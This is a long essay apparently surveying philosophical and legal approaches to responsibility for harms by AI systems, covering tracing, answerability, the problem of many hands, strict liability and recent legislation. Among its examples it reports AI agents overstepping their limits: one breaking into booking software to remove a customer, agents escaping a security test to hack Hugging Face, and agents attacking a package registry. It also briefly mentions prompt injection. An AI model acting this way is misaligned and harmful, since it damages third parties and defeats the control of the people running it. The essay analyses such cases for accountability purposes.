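The chapter also argues that Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers undermines his own view, since most people would hold an officer responsible for arming a child who then killed civilians. The officer is an easy case, though, because arming a child is wrong even if nobody dies. The epileptic driver is also easier to condemn if his doctor told him last week to stop driving than if he has had no seizure for ten years. A hospital that buys well-tested diagnostic software is more like the driver who has gone ten years without a seizure, and its responsibility when the software makes a mistake is less clear.

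### Tracing a harm back to an earlier choice

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning tracing. On this view, someone who lacked control or knowledge at the time of a harm is still responsible for it if it resulted from an earlier act that they did control, and they foresaw or should have foreseen then that the act might lead to harm of this kind. For example, a drunk driver who was unable to brake in time is responsible for the crash because he could have refused the fourth drink and should have known that drinking it might lead to a crash.

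The earlier act can also be one that left a person ignorant. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", and *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) applies the term to medical software. A manager who switches off an agent's activity log to save money cannot later use the excuse that he didn't know what the agent was doing.

Tracing cannot identify anyone responsible if no one could reasonably have expected the harm at any earlier point, and the handbook chapter accepts that a gap may remain in such cases. A company that connected an agent to its email before anyone had thought of hiding instructions in messages would have had a good excuse when the first such message arrived. A company that does the same today has a much weaker excuse, because the trick is well known. Ignorance of a kind of failure is therefore only a temporary excuse, even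 if nobody ever learns to predict the individual failures.

A risk that was known but reasonable to take is harder to deal with. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. The hospital's software, which is more accurate than he is, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He may have disagreed with it several times before and been wrong. He defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Tracing leads back to his decision to defer, which looks sensible. One system that Google tested on mammograms produced 9.4% fewer false negatives and 5.7% fewer false positives than American radiologists usually do, so a doctor who ignores such a system will also harm patients. Lang and colleagues point out that the radiologist's knowledge is partly limited either way, because using the software means giving up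 insight into the reasons for a diagnosis, and refusing it leaves him with human bias and error.

A critic could reply that a biopsy does much less harm than a missed cancer, and that the hospital should require one whenever the doctor and the software disagree. This would move the responsibility to whoever wrote the hospital's procedures. Some such cases would remain, because any procedure that allows some risk will sometimes lead to a death.

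Some philosophers consider these deaths accidents. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer hold this view and regard the urge to find someone to punish as misguided. Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) argues that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, rather than who is responsible. This seems right about blame, but a hospital that tells a widow the death was an accident still seems to owe her more than that statement.

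### Control over a risk

Tracing grants that nobody controlled the harm when it happened. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander controls something important even while an autonomous weapon is choosing its own targets. He defines control with two conditions. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give such that

1. if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
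2. if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, then has no further contact with it, and the weapon bombs a particular truck. In similar situations it would have bombed something else, or nothing, so she did not control whether it bombed that truck, but she did control whether a weapon that might bomb something was in the region. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and thinks that control over it satisfies the control condition. He compares her with a killer who switches on a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would accept the killer's lack of control over which captive dies as an excuse.

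Himmelreich adds a second comparison because the killer means harm and the commander may not. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may deserve no blame, but people can still ask her to justify the decision. Himmelreich counts this answerability as a kind of responsibility, so he does not have to show that the commander is to blame.

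Himmelreich's probabilistic outcome includes both the weapon bombing some target and the weapon bombing none, so the commander controls it only by deciding whether to send the weapon out. Matthias had already partly conceded that people are responsible for such decisions. Himmelreich also declines to say that the commander is responsible for bombing that particular truck. The bombing therefore still seems to leave a responsibility gap by his own test, since a human who chose to bomb the truck would be responsible for it. He replies that people have clear intuitions about how others may treat the commander, but not about exactly which outcome she is responsible for. That may be enough for the victims, since she can still explain why she sent the weapon out knowing what it might do.

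He leaves open how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk someone took. The answer may differ between people who use the same system. If one negotiation in a thousand ends in an unauthorised promise, a person who runs a single negotiation may reasonably ignore the possibility. A company that hosts 10,000 of them should expect about ten such promises, and the chance of none is below one in 20,000. The company therefore has much more to explain than its customer, although neither can predict which negotiation will go wrong.

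Others doubt that machines have made much difference to responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI weapons as a continuation of artillery and strategic bombing, each of which put more distance between soldiers and the people they killed without changing the morality of killing them. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects the assumption that technology has created a responsibility gap, which is shared by those who want to halt AI because of the gap and those who want to bridge it. As Oimann and Tollon explain his view, people hold one another responsible in several ways, including by blaming and by demanding reasons, and they adapt these practices to many kinds of individuals. If a machine makes one response inappropriate, the others remain available. This view is a useful corrective to writers who consider only blame, but it does not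 establish whom a victim should approach.

### Answerable without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, offers a rule for deciding that. He understands responsibility as answerability, and proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if

1. they caused it, and
2. they already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

He calls this strict answerability because it does not require fault. It resembles strict liability in that respect, but the person owes an explanation and can still escape blame by showing that they took proper care.

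Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, the special sorrow of having been the one who did it. Kiener argues that the driver owes the child's parents an answer because he caused the death and, like everyone who drives, had an obligation to guard against collisions. He might simply say that he did his best and failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the parents may still demand to hear this from him even if they already know that he was careful.

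Many philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and this death does not reflect the driver's judgement. The driver sees no reason to hit pedestrians, and looking back he finds nothing he should have done differently.

To defend his view, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a person has a reason to do something and fails to do it, even if the failure was justified, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who cannot take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Kiener applies this to the lorry driver, who was trying not to hit anybody. The driver cannot bring the child back, but if he shrugged and called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be showing contempt for the family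 and adding a second harm to the first. Giving them an answer avoids this, so Kiener concludes that the driver owes them one.

The inference from Gardner's father to the driver is debatable. The father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took every precaution that could be asked of him, so it is unclear which of his reasons remains unsatisfied. Kiener locates the failure in the mismatch between what the precautions were for and what happened. He also says that his argument is not conclusive, and presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what people expect after such accidents. Most people would expect more from the driver than from a passenger in the lorry. This counts against the rival explanation that anyone close to a tragedy should treat the bereaved decently, since that would apply equally to both.

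The view also depends on moral luck, meaning that a person's responsibility can vary with things they could not control. If two drivers take the same care but one hits a child, only that driver has anything to answer for. Himmelreich avoids this by holding commanders responsible for the risk they take. Two commanders who take the same risk are then equally responsible, even if only one's weapon kills the wrong people. Moral luck is easier to accept when the unlucky person owes an explanation than when he faces prison, which counts in Kiener's favour.

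### Crashes with more than one cause

The lorry driver acted alone, but when a self-driving car hits someone, its engineers, testers, designers, regulators and owner are all involved. Kiener considers the possibilities using two blameless people: Carol, the lead AI engineer, and Dan, who owns or operates the car.

| How the causes combine | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each is enough on its own, and both operate (symmetric overdetermination) | An anomaly in Carol's software makes the car accelerate, and so do Dan's settings | Carol and Dan |
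| One operates, and the other would have done so in its absence (pre-emption) | Dan's settings make the car speed up; otherwise a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have | Dan |
| Neither is enough alone, but together they are (joint causation) | Carol's software takes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up, and Dan's fuel-saving tyres grip badly in the wet | Carol and Dan |

When each cause was enough on its own, Carol and Dan could each point out that the crash would have happened without them. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in rejecting this excuse. On their view, a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved, so Carol and Dan can both be fully responsible although neither is solely responsible. If this is right, it undermines Tibebu and Shemtaga's requirement that everyone's shares add up to a whole. That requirement makes sense for compensation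 but not for explanations, because Dan's explanation does not replace any part of Carol's.

People may ordinarily think of responsibility more like a pie. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants judged how far the parties in a story had caused a harm and deserved blame for it. When the story also included a developer, participants gave the human user lower ratings but rated the AI about the same. These developers had skipped safety evaluations or ignored the results for profit, so unlike Carol, they were not blameless. The ratings also did not measure who owed an explanation. Still, the result suggests that each additional responsible person may make the others seem less responsible.

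Joint causation is probably the usual case with AI, and it raises the question whether a small contribution makes a person less responsible. Sara Bernstein has argued that people are responsible in proportion to what they contributed. Kiener accepts the principle but corrects her reasoning. If two assassins' bullets kill only in combination, each assassin partly causes the whole death rather than causing part of it, so both must answer for all of it. The size of a contribution is also hard to determine, because theories of causation disagree. If causing means transferring energy, each assassin contributes less than if either bullet alone would have killed. If causing means making a difference, each contributes more, because the victim would have lived had either one not fired.

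Kiener does not need to resolve this, because a person either is answerable or is not. The size of the person's contribution affects only how pressing the duty is and perhaps whom the victims should approach first.

Kiener's treatment of pre-emption is less convincing. On his account, Carol has no duty to answer for the crash because her faulty backup system played no part in it, but that is only because Dan's settings took effect first. The victim's family would surely want to hear about the backup system. Kiener can say that Carol is answerable for something else, such as building it, but then the family also has questions for people who did not cause the crash.

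### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the harms that normally go with it. Each role adds specific obligations. Engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try unusual situations, users must stay within the prescribed limits, and executives must not let commercial goals override safety. Since a small causal contribution is enough, many people will meet both of his conditions whenever an AI system does harm. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people where others see a gap. In the Davos case, they would include Heyneman, Shortwave and the developer of the underlying model.

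Kiener thinks that an abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold everyone answerable but arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. In a responsibility gap, the responsibility people want is missing, whereas in an abundance it exists but, in his words, "we cannot use what we have".

The injustice is a real danger because the person singled out is often whoever was closest to the machine. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development with AI agents, uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator is held responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent. An article on AIhub adds that these operators often prevent failures by quietly correcting the system's mistakes, and the AI then gets credit for being reliable.

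But Kiener's own account makes the dilemma less severe than he suggests. If larger contributions create stronger duties to answer, victims have a fair reason to start with those who contributed most. An organisation can also answer for its staff, as Bovens observed of the courts, so victims would have perhaps three or four companies to approach instead of many engineers and testers.

Kiener suggests another solution, in which someone well placed declares that they take responsibility. Critics of his earlier work objected that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. He can now reply that these people were answerable all along, and that the announcement only gives others permission to single them out. Lang and colleagues would have hospitals and their staff take responsibility for explaining the software's recommendations to patients and answering for past harm, and programmers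 and their companies for anticipating errors and preventing repeats. They hold that refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, which gives people only a weak incentive to accept responsibility, especially at a company whose lawyers have advised it to say nothing.

### Is an answer enough?

Gap theorists may object that Kiener doesn't address their worry that nobody deserves blame, since he identifies only people who owe explanations. Danaher argued in an earlier paper that people want to punish someone for serious harm, and that robots will leave a "retribution gap" in which this desire has no proper target. An explanation from an engineer who isn't to blame does not fill that gap.

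Kiener replies that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this is not a gap because nobody needs to be. He argues that once people have a fair and workable system for demanding answers, it is unclear what further need blame would serve, and he challenges gap theorists to name one. Blame would still be appropriate when the answers reveal that somebody was at fault, but people should not look for someone to blame before then.

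They could say the answers may be poor. The lorry driver can tell the parents what he saw and did, and investigators can compare his story with the marks on the road. Carol can describe her tests, but she may have no idea why the car accelerated. Kiener says an answer need not be detailed or sophisticated, and that an acknowledgement or apology is sometimes enough. That is plausible when everyone already knows that the person took care. When nobody knows, investigators still have to check whether the person did, and an opaque system makes that difficult.

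The answers may also have no effect. Strict answerability gives the victim a right to ask, but it doesn't give any forum the power to make a company reply or to impose the consequences that Bovens insists on. Having many people answer makes this worse. If ten people each truthfully tell a family that they took care and played only a small part, the family may still not know why the car crashed or who will stop it happening again.

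### Many hands or a collective agent

That family faces the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson identified in large organisations well before anyone applied it to AI. The 1987 ferry disaster is a standard example. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had left out lights in the captain's cabin that might have warned him. According to the handbook chapter, this is different from a responsibility gap, in which no amount of investigation would find anyone responsible. Several people were responsible for the ferry deaths, but it was hard to establish who was responsible for what, and how much.

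In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that supposed AI responsibility gaps are always one of two older problems. Which one depends on what kind of agent an AI system is, and Llorca Albareda considers three possibilities in a 2024 outline of the argument. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, they should be understood as part of a responsible collective agent, as some philosophers understand companies. If they are moral agents that cannot bear responsibility, or are not moral agents at all, the responsibility lies with the many people who built and used the system, and the difficulty is the familiar one of sorting out their contributions. AI mostly adds new things to be responsible for, such as enormous databases and the criteria used in training, and a very large number of systems in use.

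This fits most commercial AI, where dozens of teams and several companies contribute to one product. It fits less well when one person does all the work. A hobbyist might build and train a learning robot alone, then release it in her garden, where it injures a neighbour in a way she could not have predicted. Matthias's argument applies to her as much as to any elevator company, and she has nobody to share the responsibility with. Tracing handles her case fairly well, since she chose to release the robot, but Llorca Albareda gives a different answer.

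The problem of many hands may still be serious. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about groups that reach a decision by combining their members' judgements on several questions, as a hiring panel might. They showed that if such a procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome, and never makes different people responsible for different features of it, then a single member must be dictating the result. The theorem concerns voting procedures, not software, but it is a reason not to expect every shared decision to have one person who answers for all of it, unless the company gives somebody the final say.

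### Rival theories of responsibility

Oimann and Tollon think that this debate has made little progress because its participants disagree, often without saying so, about what responsibility is. Some assume that we may hold a person responsible only if that person already is responsible, through capacities such as control and knowledge. Others follow P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". They read Strawson as suggesting that the practice of holding people responsible comes first, and that to be responsible just is to be a fitting target of reactions such as resentment.

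They sort seven writers accordingly. Sparrow and Heather Roff put being responsible first and find a gap. Danaher, Himmelreich and Steven Kraaijeveld also put it first but do not conclude that there is a gap. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh put holding responsible first and find no gap. None of the writers they read puts holding responsible first and finds a gap, probably because people who see that practice as flexible expect it to adjust.

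If practice settles who is responsible, then a society that began to blame toddlers would seem to make them blameworthy. Strawson's followers avoid this by requiring the reactions to be fitting, but they then have to explain what makes a reaction fitting without relying on the capacities they had set aside. Psychologists have also found that people are willing to blame robots. Writers who put capacities first can call this a mistake, but they need to explain why. The finding is a more serious problem for Tigard, because he would have to consider whether robots really are to blame.

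The diagnosis explains why Tigard and Sparrow fail to address each other's arguments, but not why Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree, since both think responsibility depends on capacities such as control. They agree about weapons that are merely unpredictable and disagree only about a weapon that forms its own intentions. Sparrow would excuse its commander. Himmelreich thinks that if the weapon sets out to kill the wrong people, this is one more foreseeable malfunction, and that the commander accepted that risk when she gave the order.

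## The view that the law should assign responsibility in advance

Legislators can decide in advance who will pay if an agent does damage, without settling the disagreement between Sparrow and Himmelreich. Nobody then has to prove that this party foresaw the damage. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports an Australian incident involving a man who wanted a place in a full fitness class. His agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room for him. Under a negligence rule, that customer would have to argue that the man or the firm behind the agent should have expected a break-in. If the law had named one of them in advance, the customer would only have to show what the agent did and what harm it caused.

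### Dogs and employees

Rules of this kind are much older than computers and have long applied to people who keep animals. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes the keeper of a dog strictly liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it is abnormally dangerous. The keeper does not have to know whom it will bite or when. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) mentions the rule as a partial precedent for AI. The knowledge requirement may be easier to meet for AI models than for dogs, since thousands of agents can run on identical weights. If one agent breaks into a booking system, its developer has reason to worry about all the others, whereas a bite from one dog is poor evidence that another dog is dangerous.

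Employers are in a similar position under vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a delivery driver runs a red light on his round and hits someone, his employer pays, however carefully it chose and trained him. An AI agent that answers a company's email does an employee's work, but Mukherjee and Chang consider the rule an awkward fit for such agents. It covers relationships between persons and depends on the employer's right to control the work, and an AI agent is not a person in law. They imagine a hiring agent that gradually begins to discriminate against some applicants, although no manager wanted this and no policy required it. The company might keep the savings from using the agent and escape the liability, which they call an "enterprise responsibility gap". The example is less worrying than it sounds because,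 as they acknowledge, American discrimination law already makes employers liable for screening tools with discriminatory effects, even if a vendor built them.

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright, starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that because a program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, it is merely an instrument of whoever uses it, so a business cannot defend itself by saying that the program did something unintended. The business may still avoid liability if it used the program carefully, because people who use tools are normally liable only if they used them carelessly. An employer, by contrast, is liable for a careless employee even if the employer was not careless itself.

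A legislature could extend the employer's rule to AI agents by statute. Employers are liable only when the employee did something wrong, so the statute would need to define a wrong by software. The obvious test is whether a human who did the same thing would have been at fault. A human who hacked a booking system clearly would be, but one who made a reasonable-looking medical recommendation that turned out badly might not be.

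Contract law already has a rule similar to the employer's rule. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Dickinson Wright says nearly every American state has adopted, a person who uses an electronic agent can be bound by a deal it makes even if no human reviewed the terms. If a similar law had governed the Davos sponsorship, Heyneman might have owed the full 24,000 francs.

### What a strictly liable firm needs to know

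Suppose that in one task out of 10,000, an agent causes a stranger $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is $5 a task. The firm running the agent could add a check that costs $2 a task and halves the rate, which would bring the expected harm down to $2.50. In general, a precaution that costs $c$ and lowers the probability of a harm $H$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is worth taking if

$$c < (p_0 - p_1)H.$$

Here the right-hand side is $2.50, so the $2 check is worth adding. Whether the firm adds it depends on who pays for the accidents.

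| Cost per task | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm plus the cost of the check | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| What the firm pays under strict liability | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| What it pays under negligence, if courts judge the check correctly | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| What it pays under negligence, if courts never notice the omission | $0 | $2.00 |

A strictly liable firm pays for every loss, so it adds the check and saves $500,000 over a million tasks. To work this out, it needs to know the accident rate, the usual size of the loss and the effect of the check, but not which hundred of the million tasks would go wrong. The statistical predictions that Matthias dismissed are therefore enough. The victim also already knows whom to approach for compensation.

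A negligence rule can also give the firm a reason to add the check. The American judge Learned Hand set out a formula in 1947 under which a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a court applies the formula correctly, the firm has an even stronger reason to add the check, because a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. But the court has to find out that the check existed, what it cost and how much harm it would have prevented. With an AI model, the precaution might be a change to the training data whose effect only the developer has measured. If courts spot the omission in fewer than 40% of cases, the firm expects to pay less than $2 a task in damages, so skipping the check is cheaper.

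Even a perfectly informed court might not hold this firm liable. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The check prevents exactly half of the accidents, and nobody can tell which half, so each claimant can show only a 50% chance that it would have prevented theirs, which is not enough. Every claim could fail, even though the firm skipped a check that was plainly worth its cost. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to decide whether the check would have prevented a particular accident.

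If the firm always pays, however, users have less reason to write clear instructions or monitor the model's negotiations. Courts can correct for this by reducing the award when the victim was partly at fault, but that means judging precautions again, though the victim's rather than the firm's. Still, it is usually easier to judge whether a person ignored a warning than whether a firm should have changed its training data.

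### Choosing whom to name

The calculation assumes that the party who pays can also add the check. If a statute makes the deployer liable but only the developer can add the check, the deployer has to persuade the developer to do so. Two large companies can write this into a contract, but a dentist who uses an agent to book appointments cannot. Mukherjee and Chang draw on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's older idea that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For AI, that party will vary, since a developer can retrain a model and a deployer can set a spending cap in an afternoon.

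Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting cases by how dangerous the system is and whether there is someone to hold accountable for it. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they model their "canine agentic framework" on medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently for practical reasons.

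| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | **Pomeranian:** a city's chatbot for business owners | **Fox:** an open-source model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| Higher risk | **Pit bull:** software that ranks emergency patients | **Wolf:** agents that earn money and create more agents, with no human in charge |

The table's example of a Pomeranian is MyCity, a chatbot that New York launched in 2024. It told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall wrote or predicted the cheese advice, but under the framework the city still has to correct such mistakes and compensate anyone they harm. Systems in the pit bull category also need closer regulation. Those in the fox category are mostly tolerable, though a creator who released a malicious model on purpose or with extreme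 carelessness could still be liable.

Wolves are the hard case, and the category should probably cover only AI systems that nobody runs, or whose operator nobody can find. The magazine's example does not quite fit. It describes the agents that broke out of an OpenAI security test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI built those agents and was running them. A pit bull that gets over the fence still has an owner, and treating it as a wolf would release the owner from responsibility just when the owner has most to answer for.

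Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags", standardised data that identify an agent's owner, its permissions and what it can do, so that victims can more often find out whose agent harmed them. An attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, shows why tags might help. According to Dickinson Wright, the registry had to suspend new sign-ups in May 2026, and independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. Tags would not settle whether an agent's owner must pay for the harm, and a criminal would presumably remove them. A bill called the AI AGENT Act would have a federal agency identify or develop standards for verifying agents' identity and actions, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for agents' mistakes among the questions the bill leaves open.

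Mukherjee and Chang think the difficulty is more fundamental than missing labels. They describe current systems as having "fluid agency", meaning that their behaviour is partly random, develops through interaction with users, and shifts from one context to another. In their account, courts can usually place liability if either the user controlled the output or the manufacturer could foresee how people would use the product and what harm it might do. Someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot and signs it has control, and so is responsible for any mistakes in it. The maker of a narrow diagnostic tool can foresee its uses. When a system has fluid agency, both conditions can fail at once, and nobody can say which part of the result came from the human and which from the machine.

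One proposal is that the law stop trying to separate human contributions from those of AI. Under this principle of "functional equivalence", courts would treat both alike and assign liability according to who could manage the risk beforehand. In dangerous fields, this might mean strict liability for developers and wider liability for organisations that deploy AI. For common but minor harms, the proposal includes no-fault compensation modelled on the American fund for vaccine injuries. Firms that could show good practice in testing, monitoring and oversight would pay less.

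This last element brings back the problem that strict liability was meant to avoid. Suppose the discount is half and the list of good practices omits the $2 check. A firm that follows the list then expects to pay $2.50 a task in damages without the check. With it, the firm expects to pay $1.25 in damages plus $2 for the check, or $3.25, so it will leave the check out. The discount does no harm if the list is complete and up to date, but whoever writes the list has to judge precautions as a court does in a negligence case. Mukherjee and Chang may also exaggerate how often responsibility is impossible to trace. They object that logs record inputs and outputs but not the system's internal adaptation. That objection is serious in a dispute over who invented something, but the customer who lost a place in the fitness class needs to know only what the agent did and on whose behalf.

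### What California and the European Union have enacted

California has taken a smaller step. In 2025, an act known as AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The legislature acted before any defendant was known to have won with such an argument, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. The analysis gives Air Canada as an example of a defendant who tried and failed. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected this.

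AB 316 does not specify who must pay, and its final text still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. Two business groups had worried that the bill would keep out evidence about what the AI did. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make a victim's case any easier to prove. The developer of an agent that hacked a booking system in California could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the hack.

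The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products comes much closer to assigning responsibility in advance. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative. Where several companies are liable, courts can make any of them pay the whole sum.

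Several provisions are directly relevant to unpredictability. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls. If Matthias's elevator company could still update the software, it would therefore have a much harder time blaming what the elevator had learned since installation.

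The directive also makes it easier to bring a claim about an opaque system. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. How much this helps probably depends on the country. It considerably lowers the standard of proof where courts demand near certainty, but it may add little where "more likely than not" was already enough.

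One of the defences still depends on foresight. A company avoids liability if it proves that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was being brought to market or was still under the company's control. The company's own ignorance is not enough, because the test is what anyone could have known. A developer could hardly use the defence for prompt injection, which is already well known. It might succeed with a wholly new kind of failure, at least the first time. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers controls it for as long as customers use it, so the defence would stop applying once researchers discovered the defect.

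A larger limitation is that the directive makes companies pay only for harm caused by defective products. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they do have to show that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The victims of those failures would then get nothing, and the firm in the example would have no reason to add the $2 check.

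It also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and the loss of property or data that is not for professional use. Neither the Davos sponsorship nor the lost place in the fitness class would qualify. Only individuals can claim. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, so volunteer projects may not be covered.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of the remaining cases by making fault easier to establish in court. Where a company had broken a duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend on each country's law and usually require proof of fault.

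### Who answers for a driverless car

Traffic offences are a useful test because someone has to receive the ticket. By default, that has been the person in the driver's seat. Mukherjee and Chang cite the California case *People v. Riad*, in which a man whose Tesla was on Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash. They see this as an example of the nearest human being blamed. However, Autopilot only assists the driver, who is supposed to keep watching the road.

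Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility in advance for cars that drive themselves. Before such a car can go on sale, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer to a regulator for how the car drives. While the car is in control, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for speeding or running a red light. That person must still insure the car and take over when it gives proper warning. The company is not prosecuted for speeding in the driver's place, but the regulator can fine it or withdraw its authorisation.

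Police in California used to have nobody to ticket when they stopped a driverless car. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has allowed them to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

Under a British law from 2018, when a car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the software was to blame. The victim therefore does not have to take part in the dispute over the software.

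These rules work partly because roads already had traffic laws, number plates and compulsory insurance, so lawmakers only had to change who is responsible. An AI agent on the web has no equivalent of a number plate, and much of what it does isn't covered by any rule as clear as a speed limit.

### A hacking bill and the small print

US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build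 in reasonable safeguards.

The bill is narrower than Hawley's summary of his approach, "if you break it, you pay for it". It covers only hacking, and a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, so courts would still have to judge precautions. It does settle one dispute about foresight, because a developer would need to know only what its agent was *capable* of, a general fact about the system that testing can reveal. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports his prediction that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents. The worked example supports his prediction for precautions that a court can recognise.

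State lawmakers have been drafting definitions that cover unpredictable behavior too. One definition in the Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026), a bill on AI products, expressly includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in a product". This would make it harder for a developer to treat a surprising act as separate from the product it sold.

Meanwhile, companies are assigning responsibility in advance by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term has little effect on a stranger harmed by the agent, since two companies cannot sign away a third party's right to sue. But it can determine which company ends up bearing the loss. If the customer does, and only the provider can add the $2 check, the provider has no direct reason to add it. Customers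 could demand a lower price or a safer product, but few small businesses can negotiate with an AI company or know how often its product causes accidents.

Legislators can restrict contract terms that limit liability. The EU directive forbids contracts that reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. This protects consumers, but not a business that has to pay for the harm. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" in addition to its rules on developers' and deployers' liability.

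### When the named party cannot pay

Strict liability gives a firm the right incentive only if it can pay for the damage it causes. A startup worth $200 million might have agents with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the startup can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $200,000. A $1 million precaution that halved the chance would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the startup only $100,000, so the startup will not buy it. If the disaster happens, most of the victims will get nothing.

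Compulsory insurance is the standard answer. An insurer's own money is at stake, so it has reason to check the startup's precautions and set the premium accordingly. This works only if the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If it charges both the same, nobody gains by paying for the check. Keith reports in *Panel* (2026) that a panel in Washington discussed a scheme for losses too large for one insurer, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. That law requires operators of nuclear power stations to carry private insurance, and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any of them costs more than the insurance covers. It also caps their total liability, so part of an extreme loss could still fall on the public. Weinstock suggests industry insurance pools or government compensation funds for harm by agents that nobody can trace to a human. The EU directive lets countries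 use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable company is insolvent.

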